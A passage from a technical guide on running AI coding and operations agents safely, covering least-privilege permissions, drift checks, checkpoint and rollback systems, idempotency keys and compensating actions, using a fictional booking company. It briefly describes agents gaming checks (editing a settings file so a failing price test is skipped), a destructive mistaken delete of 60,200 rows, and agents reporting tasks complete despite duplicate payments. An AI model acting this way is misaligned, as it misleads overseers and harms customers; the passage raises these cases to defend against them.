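Training can also help an agent avoid using more authority than it needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to do this on 1,500 tasks. In the best training run, the share of runs that the model completed safely on 500 new tasks rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Tu and Tu say that such training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

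### Changing the permissions later

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to widen their access in stages. An agent that can write to a production database goes beyond this advice, but the booking company can still widen access gradually. It can start the agent with access to staging and the read-only replica, and add `agent_maint` only after several weeks of good results. The agencies also say that an agent must not be able to change its own privileges, and that services should check permissions at every request. If a service checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission after the company has withdrawn it.

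Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible system but have not yet tested it. The agent starts with few permissions and borrows others for a limited time, using up part of a budget. Powerful permissions use more of the budget, and the amount rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. One forbidden combination is being able to read untrusted material, hold sensitive data, and either send information out or change other systems. A session with one of these three abilities uses 1.5 times the normal amount for a permission, and a session with two uses three times the normal amount. No session can have all three.

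The company can apply the combination rule without a budget. For example, a session that reads customers' emails and can send messages should not have access to booking records.

The company can use the proxy's log to adjust the agent's permissions. After three months, it can withdraw permissions the agent has never used, except those needed for rare jobs such as the yearly price update. If the log shows that the proxy keeps refusing a harmless request, the company can add a rule allowing it, so that a frustrated engineer doesn't give the agent an administrator's token instead.

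## Keeping the runtime in a known state and rolling it back

Even an agent that stays within narrow permissions changes a lot in its runtime by installing packages, editing settings and leaving programs running. When a run goes wrong, an engineer can undo those changes only by knowing what the runtime looked like before, so the booking company records a known state.

### What the baseline contains

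People usually refer to a sandbox's image by a tag such as `agent-base:latest`, but anyone who can write to the image store can later point that tag at different files. A digest is a long number calculated from the image's contents, so it always refers to the same files. The booking company starts each microVM from an image identified by its digest.

The agent installs more packages once the sandbox is running. If the website's code specifies "version 2 or later" of a library, two runs a week apart may install different versions. A lock file pins these dependencies by listing the exact version and checksum of every package, including those that other packages depend on. The installation fails if a download doesn't match its checksum.

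The agent's standing instructions, the harness settings, the network rules and the permission table belong in version control, which records who made each change and when, and keeps earlier versions to restore. The harness settings should name an exact model version, because a provider may redirect a general model name to a newer model that behaves differently. The company keeps all this in a repository that the agent can't write to.

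Cloud resources need one more record, Terraform's state file, which can be wrong or missing even if the Terraform files that declare the resources are right. The DataTalks.Club deletion began this way. The company keeps its state file in shared storage rather than on anyone's laptop. The storage keeps old versions and locks the file while someone is using it, so that two people can't overwrite each other's changes.

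### Finding drift

Drift is any difference between the declared state and the actual one. The company finds it by exporting the actual state and comparing it with the declared state.

| Part of the runtime | Declared in | How to compare | Example of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox files | The image | List the files that differ from the image | A new scheduled job |
| Packages | The lock file | List the installed versions | A newer date library |
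| Resources that Terraform manages | Terraform files | Run `terraform plan` | A firewall rule that someone opened for a test |
| Other cloud resources | Nowhere | Compare the provider's inventory with the state file | A forgotten server |
| Database structure, accounts and scheduled jobs | SQL files in version control | Export the current definitions and compare | A nightly delete |

`terraform plan` queries the cloud provider about each resource in the state file, then lists the changes that would make the actual resources match the declaration. An empty list means those resources haven't drifted. The plan doesn't cover a server that the agent created directly through the provider's API, because that server isn't in the state file. The company needs the provider's full inventory to find it.

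If the agent had scheduled the nightly clean-up job from the mistaken delete inside the database, the comparison in the last row of the table would catch it, but Terraform wouldn't, because it doesn't check there. Scheduling a job inside PostgreSQL requires an add-on such as pg_cron. A drift check can't find missing bookings, because customers change bookings all day and there is no declared state to compare them with.

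When the check finds a difference, an engineer either reverses the change or adds it to the declaration. Reversing every difference automatically is risky because the error may be in the record. If a plan would create or destroy far more than anyone has changed, the engineer should check the state file first.

### Discarding the environment or keeping it

The booking company destroys its microVM after each run, so a bad change inside the sandbox lasts at most one run. Destroying it also deletes unfinished work, and the next run has to reinstall its packages.

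*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (AWS, 2026) describes a folder that remains after the session's microVM shuts down. AWS launched the feature in preview in March 2026. The service copies what the agent writes in the folder to durable storage. When the customer resumes the session, a new microVM attaches the folder, and the agent finds its source files, installed packages and git history in place. Each session can store up to 1 GB, and AWS keeps the data for 14 days of inactivity. The folder holds only files, so the agent has to restart any program that was running.

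The folder preserves the agent's mistakes along with its work. Suppose that in its second session the agent can't get a price test to pass, so it edits a local settings file to make the test runner skip that test. The remaining tests pass in the next three sessions, and nobody has a reason to look at the settings file. A harmful package that the agent installed would also be there in each later session. If the company had discarded the environment after the second session, the price test would have failed again in the third.

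A compromise is to start every run from the clean image and carry over only what the company has chosen to keep. The agent pushes its code to a branch, and an engineer can review the changes before anyone relies on them. The agent can save its notes for later runs in the same way. A persistent folder makes more sense for a task that takes days and produces large intermediate files. The company should then run the drift check on the folder at the start of each session, when it is still easy to tell which session made a change.

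### Three levels of checkpoint

A clean image returns the sandbox to the start of the run. To return to a later point, the operator needs a checkpoint, and products differ widely in what their checkpoints save. Wu and colleagues sorted 12 agent systems by what a rollback restores. Some restore the state of the agent framework, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. Others restore the workspace, usually the project's files. A third group restores the whole operating system or virtual machine, including the memory of running programs.

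Suppose the booking company's agent is changing how the website calculates discounts. The company saves a checkpoint at 10:00. In the next 20 minutes the agent edits `prices.py` in the project folder, upgrades a date library in a system folder, starts a test web server that loads the new `prices.py`, and adds a `discount` column to the staging database. At 10:20 an engineer decides to go back to 10:00.

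| Change since 10:00 | Framework checkpoint | Workspace checkpoint | Whole-system checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes of conversation | Removed | Depends on the product | Removed only if the harness runs in the sandbox |
| Edited `prices.py` | Stays | Reversed | Reversed |
| New date library | Stays | Stays | Reversed |
| Running test server | Stays | Stays | Gone |
| New column in staging | Stays | Stays | Stays |

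None of the three removes the column, because the staging database is outside the sandbox. The booking company's harness also runs on a separate server, so even restoring a snapshot of the whole microVM leaves the conversation at 10:20. The company has to save and restore the conversation and the microVM together.

Frameworks for building agent workflows differ in when they save state. LangGraph saves after every round of steps, while CrewAI normally saves after each completed task. If an operator resumes from an earlier round in LangGraph, LangGraph runs the later steps again, including their tool calls.

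Among the workspace tools, Hermes saves a checkpoint of the project's files before it writes to a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. It doesn't save one before a destructive command that it fails to recognise. By default, Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB, so a rollback would not restore a 40 MB test database. A rollback removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline saves a checkpoint after file changes and terminal commands, and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

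E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, saves files and memory together, but only when the customer's application requests a snapshot. To roll back, the application creates a new sandbox from that snapshot. An operator who forgets to request a snapshot before a risky step cannot restore the state that preceded it.

### Why files and processes have to go back together

Suppose the engineer restores only the project folder. `prices.py` is back to the 10:00 version, but the test server is still running the new version from memory. The agent sends the server a test booking, gets the right discount and reports that the code works, even though the code it tested is no longer on the disk.

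Restoring a process but not its files is just as bad, because the process continues with information from 10:00 about files that have since changed. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) list some of what a process holds in memory, including open files, imported code and assumptions about which packages are installed. They argue that a checkpoint must capture files and memory at the same moment, and that a restored process must not continue until its files are back in place.

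The conversation history can also stop matching the files. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a code repository, scans the clean files and records that the scan passed. If someone then restores the files from before the clean-up but keeps the record, the agent may rely on the scan of the clean files and release the infected repository as verified. Cline's option to restore only the files can cause this mismatch, so an operator who uses it should have the agent repeat any tests.

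### How DeltaBox saves and restores a sandbox

Copying all the files and memory to save them is slow. Dong and colleagues found that, between one step and the next, an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files in a coding agent's sandbox changed. DeltaBox therefore uses copy-on-write, in which old and new versions share data until a program changes it, and only the changed part needs a copy.

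For files, DeltaBox extends a standard Linux feature called an overlay, which stacks several layers of files and presents them as one folder. Only the top layer accepts changes. For memory, it uses `fork`, a system call that creates a second copy of a running process. The two copies share memory until one of them writes to it. In the discount task, a checkpoint and a rollback would work like this:

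1. The agent finishes a command and waits for the model's next reply, so nothing in the sandbox is halfway through a change.
2. The worker process, which carries out the agent's commands in the sandbox, forks. DeltaBox freezes the new copy and keeps it as a template.
3. DeltaBox makes the top file layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. The frozen process and the frozen layer are now a matching pair.
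4. The agent edits `prices.py`. The edited version goes into the new layer, and the old one stays untouched underneath. On a suitable file system, Linux copies only the 4 KB blocks that the edit changes.
5. The engineer asks for a rollback. DeltaBox ends the current worker, switches back to the earlier file layers and forks the template again.
6. Once both parts are ready, the new worker receives its next command and continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

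Ordinary Linux overlays fix their layers when the folder is first attached. Changing them means detaching the folder, which is impossible while a program has a file open in it. DeltaBox adds a kernel module that switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds and redirects open files when a program next uses them.

The process half has more restrictions. `fork` copies only one thread, so DeltaBox can use the template only when the worker has a single thread and no other programs running under it. DeltaBox keeps connections to the model in a separate process for the same reason. It also saves each checkpoint to a file in the background with CRIU, an existing Linux tool for saving processes. If the agent's test server is running during the checkpoint, DeltaBox has to restore from that file instead of the template.

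Templates also use memory. In a long search with no limit on templates, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can delete old templates and restore from the saved files instead, which takes longer but produces the same state.

### How fast it is, and when the speed matters

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on agents fixing bugs in open-source Python projects. The agents used tree search, trying a fix, scoring it, then returning to an earlier state to try another. Each run had 30 rounds and needed about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. The researchers ran the other systems on the same workload, with E2B and CubeSandbox installed on their own hardware.

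| System | Average checkpoint | Average restore | What it restores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Worker process and project folder |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | Whole virtual machine |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | Whole virtual machine |

DeltaBox took 9.29 milliseconds to restore from a CRIU file. Copying the files back and repeating every earlier command, which needs no special software, took 14.2 seconds. In replays of complete runs, saving and restoring took up 39 to 51% of the total time with E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work don't delay the agent because they happen while it waits for the model.

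The developers made these measurements themselves, and the systems restore different amounts of state. DeltaBox does not save the microVM's kernel or files outside the folder it manages, so it would leave the upgraded date library in place, while E2B would reverse the upgrade. If an attacker had taken over the kernel, a DeltaBox rollback would not remove them. After a suspected attack, the company should destroy the microVM and start a new one from the image.

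For the booking company, the difference in speed is small. If it saved a whole-system checkpoint after each of 200 tool calls, E2B's average would add about 214 seconds to the run. Most of those checkpoints would be unnecessary because many commands only read files. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, 77% of checkpoints followed read-only steps, and skipping that share would cut the delay to about 49 seconds. Saving only before five risky steps would add about five seconds. If the company restores only once a month, it hardly matters whether a restore takes half a second or two milliseconds.

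Checkpoint and restore speed matters in tree search because the agent returns to an earlier state after almost every attempt. It also matters in training, where a developer may start 64 copies of one sandbox at once. An operator with one agent that works straight through its task can choose a checkpoint system based on what it saves and ignore differences of a few milliseconds in speed.

### Whether rollback helps an agent finish its task

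Fast rollback is only useful if the agent does better afterwards. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this by letting agents decide when to go back. The software saves a checkpoint of the conversation and the project folder each time the agent queries the model. The agent gets two extra tools, one that lists earlier checkpoints and one that returns to a chosen checkpoint. To go back, the agent must write a note about what went wrong, and the software adds that note to the restored conversation.

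The main test was MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. When a submission fails, the agent receives a description of the first unmet requirement. A run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. The researchers compared four strategies and also ran three of them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of 89 tasks.

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
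| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Continue, but block actions that a second model judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Rewind with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

Rewinding gave the highest success rate in every column. However, the researchers built MettleBench themselves, and many of its tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history. Rollback can help more on such tasks. Terminal-Bench is the fairer test, and there rewinding solved about four more tasks out of 89 than continuing did. On MettleBench with GPT-5.4 mini, rewinding's advantage over starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

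One of the tasks shows what rewinding can save. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical image files and produce a catalogue, while keeping six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With each strategy the results were different:

- The agent that continued repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. It made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.
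- The agent that started again got the originals back each time but lost its repairs. After 26 restarts it ended at eight out of ten.
- The agent that could rewind made the same mistake with the setting. It went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, changed the setting and met all ten.

The researchers also tested AgentRewind with one part removed at a time. When it restored the conversation but not the files, success with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for agents that never rolled back. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent working from an out-of-date account of its own files. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

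In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and gave each a second attempt from the same state. Agents that could rewind completed 15 of them, compared with 4 for agents that could only continue. AgentRewind restores only the files in the project folder, and even there it misses a few things. For example, if the folder is a git repository, it restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the history.

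The larger problem for an operator is that agents in production often aren't told when they have failed, whereas agents in MettleBench were. When the booking company's agent deleted 60,200 rows, PostgreSQL returned a normal success message, so the agent would have had no reason to roll back.

### Rollback, reflection and both together

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the agent noticing its own failure. The agent can still ask to go back, but the same language model, in a separate reviewer role, also checks the run every four to eight steps. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system queries the model twice more to choose a checkpoint. The first query narrows the search to the stretch where the error probably began, and the second picks the latest checkpoint there that avoids the problem. The system then writes down lessons from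 the failed attempt and adds them to the restored run.

The researchers tested the parts separately, so their results show how much each contributes. The figures below are success rates on 271 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recovery | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
| Rollback only | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
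| Reflection only | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

With DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone gained about four tasks, which could easily be chance. Both together gained about 24. The combination also did best with the other two models, though with Qwen3-14B it was barely ahead of rollback alone.

How far back the run goes also matters. With Qwen3.8-27B, a version that kept the lessons but always returned to the beginning succeeded in 71.59% of tasks, less than reflection without rollback. Restarting also did worse than continuing in Zhuang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench test. An agent that goes back too far has to redo correct work, and may get it wrong the second time or run out of steps.

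Frequent rollback can lower an agent's success rate. GA-Rollback, an earlier method that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, rolled back about three times per task on ScienceWorld. With DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded in 53.51% of tasks, compared with 67.89% for an agent with no recovery. Yu and colleagues' own method rolled back fewer than 1.3 times per task with every model.

The combination did not score highest in every test. On GAIA, a set of research questions that need web searches and file tools, Qwen3.8-27B scored 50.66% with the combination and 52.63% with Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with written lessons. Yu and colleagues partly attribute this to the 24-step limit, which left little room to retry after a rollback.

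### Why a restored run repeats its mistake

A language model chooses its next action from its input, so if an operator restores the files, processes and conversation exactly, the model receives the same input that led to the mistake. Some systems add randomness to the choice, so the agent might do something else this time, but Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with that randomness turned off. That helps explain why success fell to 51.2% when they removed the note.

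In the mistaken delete, the agent had concluded that bookings without a customer account were test bookings. If the company could restore the sandbox, the conversation and even the database to 13:59, the agent would very probably write the same statement again, because it would see the same request and the same table in which test bookings have no account. To get a different result, the engineer has to change the input, for example by adding: "Guests also book without an account. Test bookings have a reference that starts with TEST."

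A rollback can also fail to go back far enough to remove the original error. If the agent formed a wrong idea at 13:40, every checkpoint since then contains it. If the idea comes from a mistake in the agent's standing instructions, every checkpoint in every run contains it, and the company has to correct the baseline.

One of Yu and colleagues' failed runs combines both problems with a third. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop in a simulated house. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could carry only one object, every later attempt to pick something up failed with the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer blamed the sink and the other objects. The first rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was already holding the towel. The fourth returned it to a point where its hand was empty, but it immediately picked up the towel again. By then its saved lessons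 described the cloth as something it couldn't pick up. The run used nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint, and ended at the 100-step limit.

The lessons were meant to prevent a repeat but made one more likely. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the model to name the conditions under which an action failed in each lesson. For example, "the cloth can't be picked up" rules out the right solution, while "picking up the cloth failed while holding a towel" leaves it open. The model still wrote lessons without the conditions, because the simulator's message didn't include the cause. Yu and colleagues also instruct the reviewer not to order a rollback when the only problem is that the agent believes something its saved knowledge contradicts, since rolling back doesn't change a belief.

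The booking company can use these results without installing either system. Before risky steps, it checkpoints the whole system and records the matching point in the conversation. Before a rollback, an engineer saves a copy of the failed sandbox, because the rollback would erase the evidence of what went wrong. The engineer then reads the log, finds where the wrong idea first appeared, returns to a checkpoint before that point and writes the correction into the restored conversation. If the agent fails again after two rollbacks to the same checkpoint, the company ends the run and gives the task to a person.

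## Handling actions that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback doesn't return money an agent has spent or unsend its emails. It also erases the agent's record of these actions, so the agent may repeat them.

### How one refund becomes two

The booking company's agent has no access to payments. Suppose the company adds a second agent to handle refunds, and a guest who cancelled is owed $180.

1. At 11:00 the harness saves a checkpoint. The agent has read the cancellation and decided to send the refund.
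2. At 11:01 the agent sends the request, and the payment provider pays the guest.
3. At 11:02 the agent asks for a receipt. The reply is garbled and the run crashes.
4. The harness restores the 11:00 checkpoint. According to the restored conversation, the guest is still waiting for the money.
5. The agent sends the refund again, and the guest now has $360.

The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the keys it has processed. If a key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result instead of repeating the payment. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the payment company Stripe also rejects a repeated key if the request details have changed.

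An ordinary program creates the key once and stores it for retries, but an agent writes its request from scratch each time. If the model made up a random key at 11:01, a rollback to 11:00 erases it. The restored agent then makes up a different key, and the provider treats the request as a new refund. Turning off the model's randomness doesn't reliably prevent this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that small rounding differences in the processors can still change the text a model writes.

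The test used Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B, connected to a simulated bank that checked transfer references for duplicates. The checkpoint came just before the transfer. All ten runs that were restored to it paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten trials with one model and the checkpoint in the worst possible place do not show how often this happens in production. But the bank's duplicate check was working properly in every trial and did not stop any of the repeat payments.

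Zheng and colleagues also collected users' reports from 12 agent frameworks, including reports of CrewAI resending emails and of repeated charges in n8n, a workflow tool. One of the Cursor reports instead describes an undo that reverted other agents' work.

A rollback can also restore a one-time approval that has already been used. In two tests, a simulated service that only checked whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. The company should therefore keep the record of used approvals on the server that accepts them, where a rollback of the agent can't change it.

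### Five ways a resumed run goes wrong

The repeated refund is one of a wider group of problems in which a correctly restored checkpoint still leads to a wrong result. Wu and colleagues identified five ways this can happen. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and checked for all five failures. One execution could have several.

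| Failure | Example at the booking company | Share of executions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checkpoint leaves out something the run needs | The conversation resumes after a package installation, but the new sandbox lacks the package | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The agent's notes record passed tests, but the code is from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The agent resumes with a list of guests to email, and one has since cancelled | 11.4% |
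| The second attempt takes a different path | An engineer approved a refund for one booking, and the resumed agent picks another | 67.7% |
| An external effect is missing from the restored record | The agent doesn't know that it has already sent the refund | 2.3% |

The 2.3% rate is misleadingly low for an agent that makes payments. Most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, so few of them had external effects. The true rate for a payment agent lies somewhere between 2.3% and the more than 90% in the researchers' tests with forced interruptions, depending on how often runs crash after an action but before its checkpoint is saved.

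The two figures near 67% need the opposite correction, because Wu and colleagues counted differences that could change a task's outcome, whether or not they did any damage. Which failures occur also depends on the type of checkpoint. E2B, which saves the whole virtual machine, had neither of the first two failures in the table, but it had the other three.

Operators can reduce the problem of a changed outside world by having the agent write down exact facts. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the executions, such as "now" and "current state", that can mean something else after a restore. For example, the agent can write "guests arriving after 14:00 on 3 May" instead of "guests arriving later today", which means something different the next day.

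A framework's documentation doesn't reliably show whether a resumed run will repeat finished work. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with fixed programs and no language model, so the results reflect the frameworks alone. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had external effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated recorded work after a crash, but not after a planned pause for human input. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that earlier work may run again and tells them to make it safe to repeat.

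Khan also had several processes resume the same paused approval at once. In most configurations, each process carried out the approved action. To check for both problems, an operator can have the agent take a harmless action that adds a line to a file on another server, stop the run abruptly after that action, resume it, and count the lines.

### Why checking first is not enough

An agent can also pay twice without any rollback. If a request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. It can check the list of payments and try again only if this one is missing.

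Li tested how well checking before a retry prevents duplicate actions, using 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents posted messages, charged cards, sent emails and started software releases on six simulated services, which sometimes failed. When a service had completed the request but its reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, because the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

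Li proves that better models can't remove the 56% by checking more carefully. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent finds no payment on the list. The network may have lost the request, or it may deliver it later. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it has to treat them the same way. If it never retries, the guest goes unpaid whenever the request was lost. If it retries after ten minutes, the guest is paid twice whenever the original request takes longer than that to arrive.

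Waiting before checking whether a request took effect works only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. In a test where delayed requests took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service supported idempotency keys and a program attached them automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, and the average time was 1.5 minutes.

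Keys also helped when the model had to supply them. In the original set-up, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. When Li extended key support to every action that could create a duplicate, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs in which something failed.

This result differs from the ten out of ten in the ACRFence experiment because the two studies tested different situations. Li's agents still had their first request in the conversation and could copy its key. They reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none of those created a duplicate. An agent changed the key in only two retries, and both created duplicates. A restored agent always has to use a new key, because the rollback has removed the original.

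Some client libraries automatically retry failed requests. Li also found that automatic retries without keys cut the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%, so the operator should turn these retries off for any action that lacks a key. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The booking company therefore can't rely on the agent's report and should compare its refunds with the payment provider's list every day.

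### Keeping a record outside the checkpoint

The remedy for the lost key is to store it somewhere the rollback doesn't reach, and to have an ordinary program create it. At the booking company, the broker that holds the payment credential can do both. A refund then works as follows:

1. The agent asks the broker to refund cancellation 7731. It doesn't supply a key or an amount.
2. The broker looks up the cancellation, finds that the guest is owed $180, and creates the key `refund-7731`.
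3. Before contacting the provider, it writes the key, the amount and the word "started" to a record that the agent can't change.
4. It sends the request with the key. When the provider confirms the refund, the broker saves the reply and changes "started" to "done".
5. If a restored agent asks for the same refund, the broker finds the entry. If it is marked "done", the broker returns the saved reply and sends nothing.
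6. If the entry is still marked "started", the broker can't tell whether the provider received the request. It sends it again with the same key, which is safe because the provider will pay only once.

The last step covers the gap that Wu and colleagues found both when the system saves before acting and when it acts before saving. This step depends on the provider supporting keys, because the broker's record alone can't show what happened to a request that got no reply. Khan, who built a similar record for LangGraph, also relies on a key at the service for that case. The company should also find out how long the provider keeps a key, since the provider may treat a much later retry as a new request.

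*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a block of time. This is better than a key the model makes up, but if each block lasts an hour, a request made at 11:58 and retried at 12:01 gets a new key. So does a retry in which the model rewords the reason for the refund. A key based on the cancellation number avoids both problems and still distinguishes two separate refunds to the same guest.

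The text of a request is not enough to tell a repeat from a new action. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that the runtime has to record which requests belong to the same action, because two histories with identical requests and approvals can require opposite decisions. ACRFence's proposed remedy would have a second language model compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier ones. It would return the saved reply for a repeat, and block a request with a different recipient until someone explicitly started a new branch. Its designers have not implemented or evaluated it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. For a company that already numbers its refunds, looking up the refund number is simpler and more reliable.

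Some services, including many email systems, don't accept keys. For these, *Verified Tool Calls* recommends checking before each retry and describes the remaining risk as a small window. Li's 56% suggests that the window can be large when requests arrive late. The company has to decide whether a duplicated action or a missed one is worse. A guest will probably not mind getting the same arrival instructions twice, so the broker can retry. For a bank transfer without a key, it should stop and ask a person. When Li's agents had no way to check an action, the strongest models usually asked, and they created fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could check (28% to 31%).

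### Holding outgoing actions until the end

A record of past actions prevents an agent from repeating them, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking a wrong action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) delays external effects until the agent has finished, so that a program can check the whole task before any of them happen.

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a separate copy of the project. It puts emails, messages and other outgoing requests in a queue called the effect outbox.
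2. It records which earlier results each file change and queued action is based on.
3. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the changes and the queue together against the operator's rules. Some actions may also need a person's approval.
4. If everything passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real project and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.
5. After a crash, unsent actions stay in the queue. Cordon doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it marks the action for review or compensation.

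Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action, such as sending out a secret or deleting a large number of files. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, noticed another five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the workflows themselves, around dangers that a program can detect by looking at the whole task, as Cordon does. The test is therefore little evidence of how Cordon handles mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, it would probably allow a refund of a normal amount to the wrong guest.

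For the booking company, the main benefit of the queue is that an engineer or a rule can check the total number of pending actions. If an agent drafts 150 apologies for double bookings, each looks reasonable alone, but so many at once might mean the agent has confused two lists.

Holding an action back is a problem when the agent needs its result to continue. If the email to the guest must include the refund's reference number, the refund has to go out first. The company can split the work into two tasks, checking and releasing the refund before the agent starts on the email. Delay can also make a correct action wrong, for instance if the guest withdraws the cancellation while the refund is in the queue. The broker should look up the cancellation again just before it sends the money.

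### Reversing what has already happened

Once an action has left the outbox, the company can only offset it. Suppose an agent moves a guest to a larger cottage, charges the $60 difference, and then discovers that it has the wrong guest. The compensating actions are to refund the $60 and move the guest back to the old cottage. The order of these actions can matter, and the company needs to know which cottage the guest had before and how much the guest was charged.

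*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) records which operations depend on which others. When an operation fails, the system uses these dependencies to determine which compensating actions to run and in what order. It stores the information each action needs separately from the agents' conversations, so that information is still available even if the harness has shortened the conversation.

PLANARIAN, a runtime built by Guo and colleagues, generates compensating actions automatically and coordinates them with a rollback of the sandbox. Its prototype generates these actions only for SQL databases.

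1. A proxy receives each SQL statement before the database does. If it can't make the statement reversible, it refuses it.
2. Otherwise it puts three steps into one transaction. It copies the rows that are about to change, executes the statement, and records which rows the statement affected.
3. It adds the reversing action to an undo log.
4. On rollback, PLANARIAN stops the sandbox and applies the reversing actions from newest to oldest. It then restores the sandbox's files and processes.

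PLANARIAN doesn't rewind the conversation, so the agent still knows what it tried.

With this proxy in place, the booking company could have reversed the mistaken delete in minutes. The proxy would have held copies of all 60,200 rows, and the company would have kept every booking made since the 02:00 backup. However, the copies are in the same database and deleting the storage volume would destroy them too, so the undo log can't replace a backup.

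Guo and colleagues measured the overhead by replaying recorded requests from 50 PostgreSQL tasks. They took a snapshot after every request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The total time rose by 3%, which most operators could ignore. Each database request took about 1.3 times as long, but this added less than 0.3% because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

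The larger obstacle is that PLANARIAN guarantees a consistent rollback only if no other user reads or changes the records the agent works on. That may be true of a private test database, but customers use the booking company's production database all day. Suppose the agent changes the dates of a booking at 14:00, and the guest adds a second child to it at 14:20. If the company reverses the agent's change at 14:30 by restoring the old row, the second child disappears from the booking. A safer method is to check first whether the row is still as the agent left it, and to pass the case to an engineer if it isn't.

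A compensating action is itself an external effect. The $60 refund can time out or be sent twice, so it needs an idempotency key and an entry in the broker's record, like any other payment.

### Sorting the company's actions

The company can sort its agents' actions in advance by how it would reverse them. An action is restorable if a checkpoint or a fresh copy can undo all its effects. It is compensable if the company can offset it without anyone else's agreement. Otherwise the company should treat it as irreversible.

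| Action | Class | What remains after a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit code or install packages in the sandbox | Restorable | Nothing |
| Change the staging database | Restorable | Nothing, if the company can recreate staging |
| Change a booking in production | Compensable | Anything guests or staff did because of the wrong entry |
| Release a new version of the website | Compensable | Whatever the faulty version did to bookings and payments |
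| Charge a guest's card | Compensable | Two entries on the guest's statement, and perhaps a complaint |
| Refund a guest | Irreversible | The lost money, unless the guest agrees to return it |
| Email a guest | Irreversible | The email |
| Send guests' data to an outside service | Irreversible | The other party's copy |

Each class has its own rule:

- **Restorable:** save a checkpoint or confirm that a fresh copy exists, then let the agent work freely.
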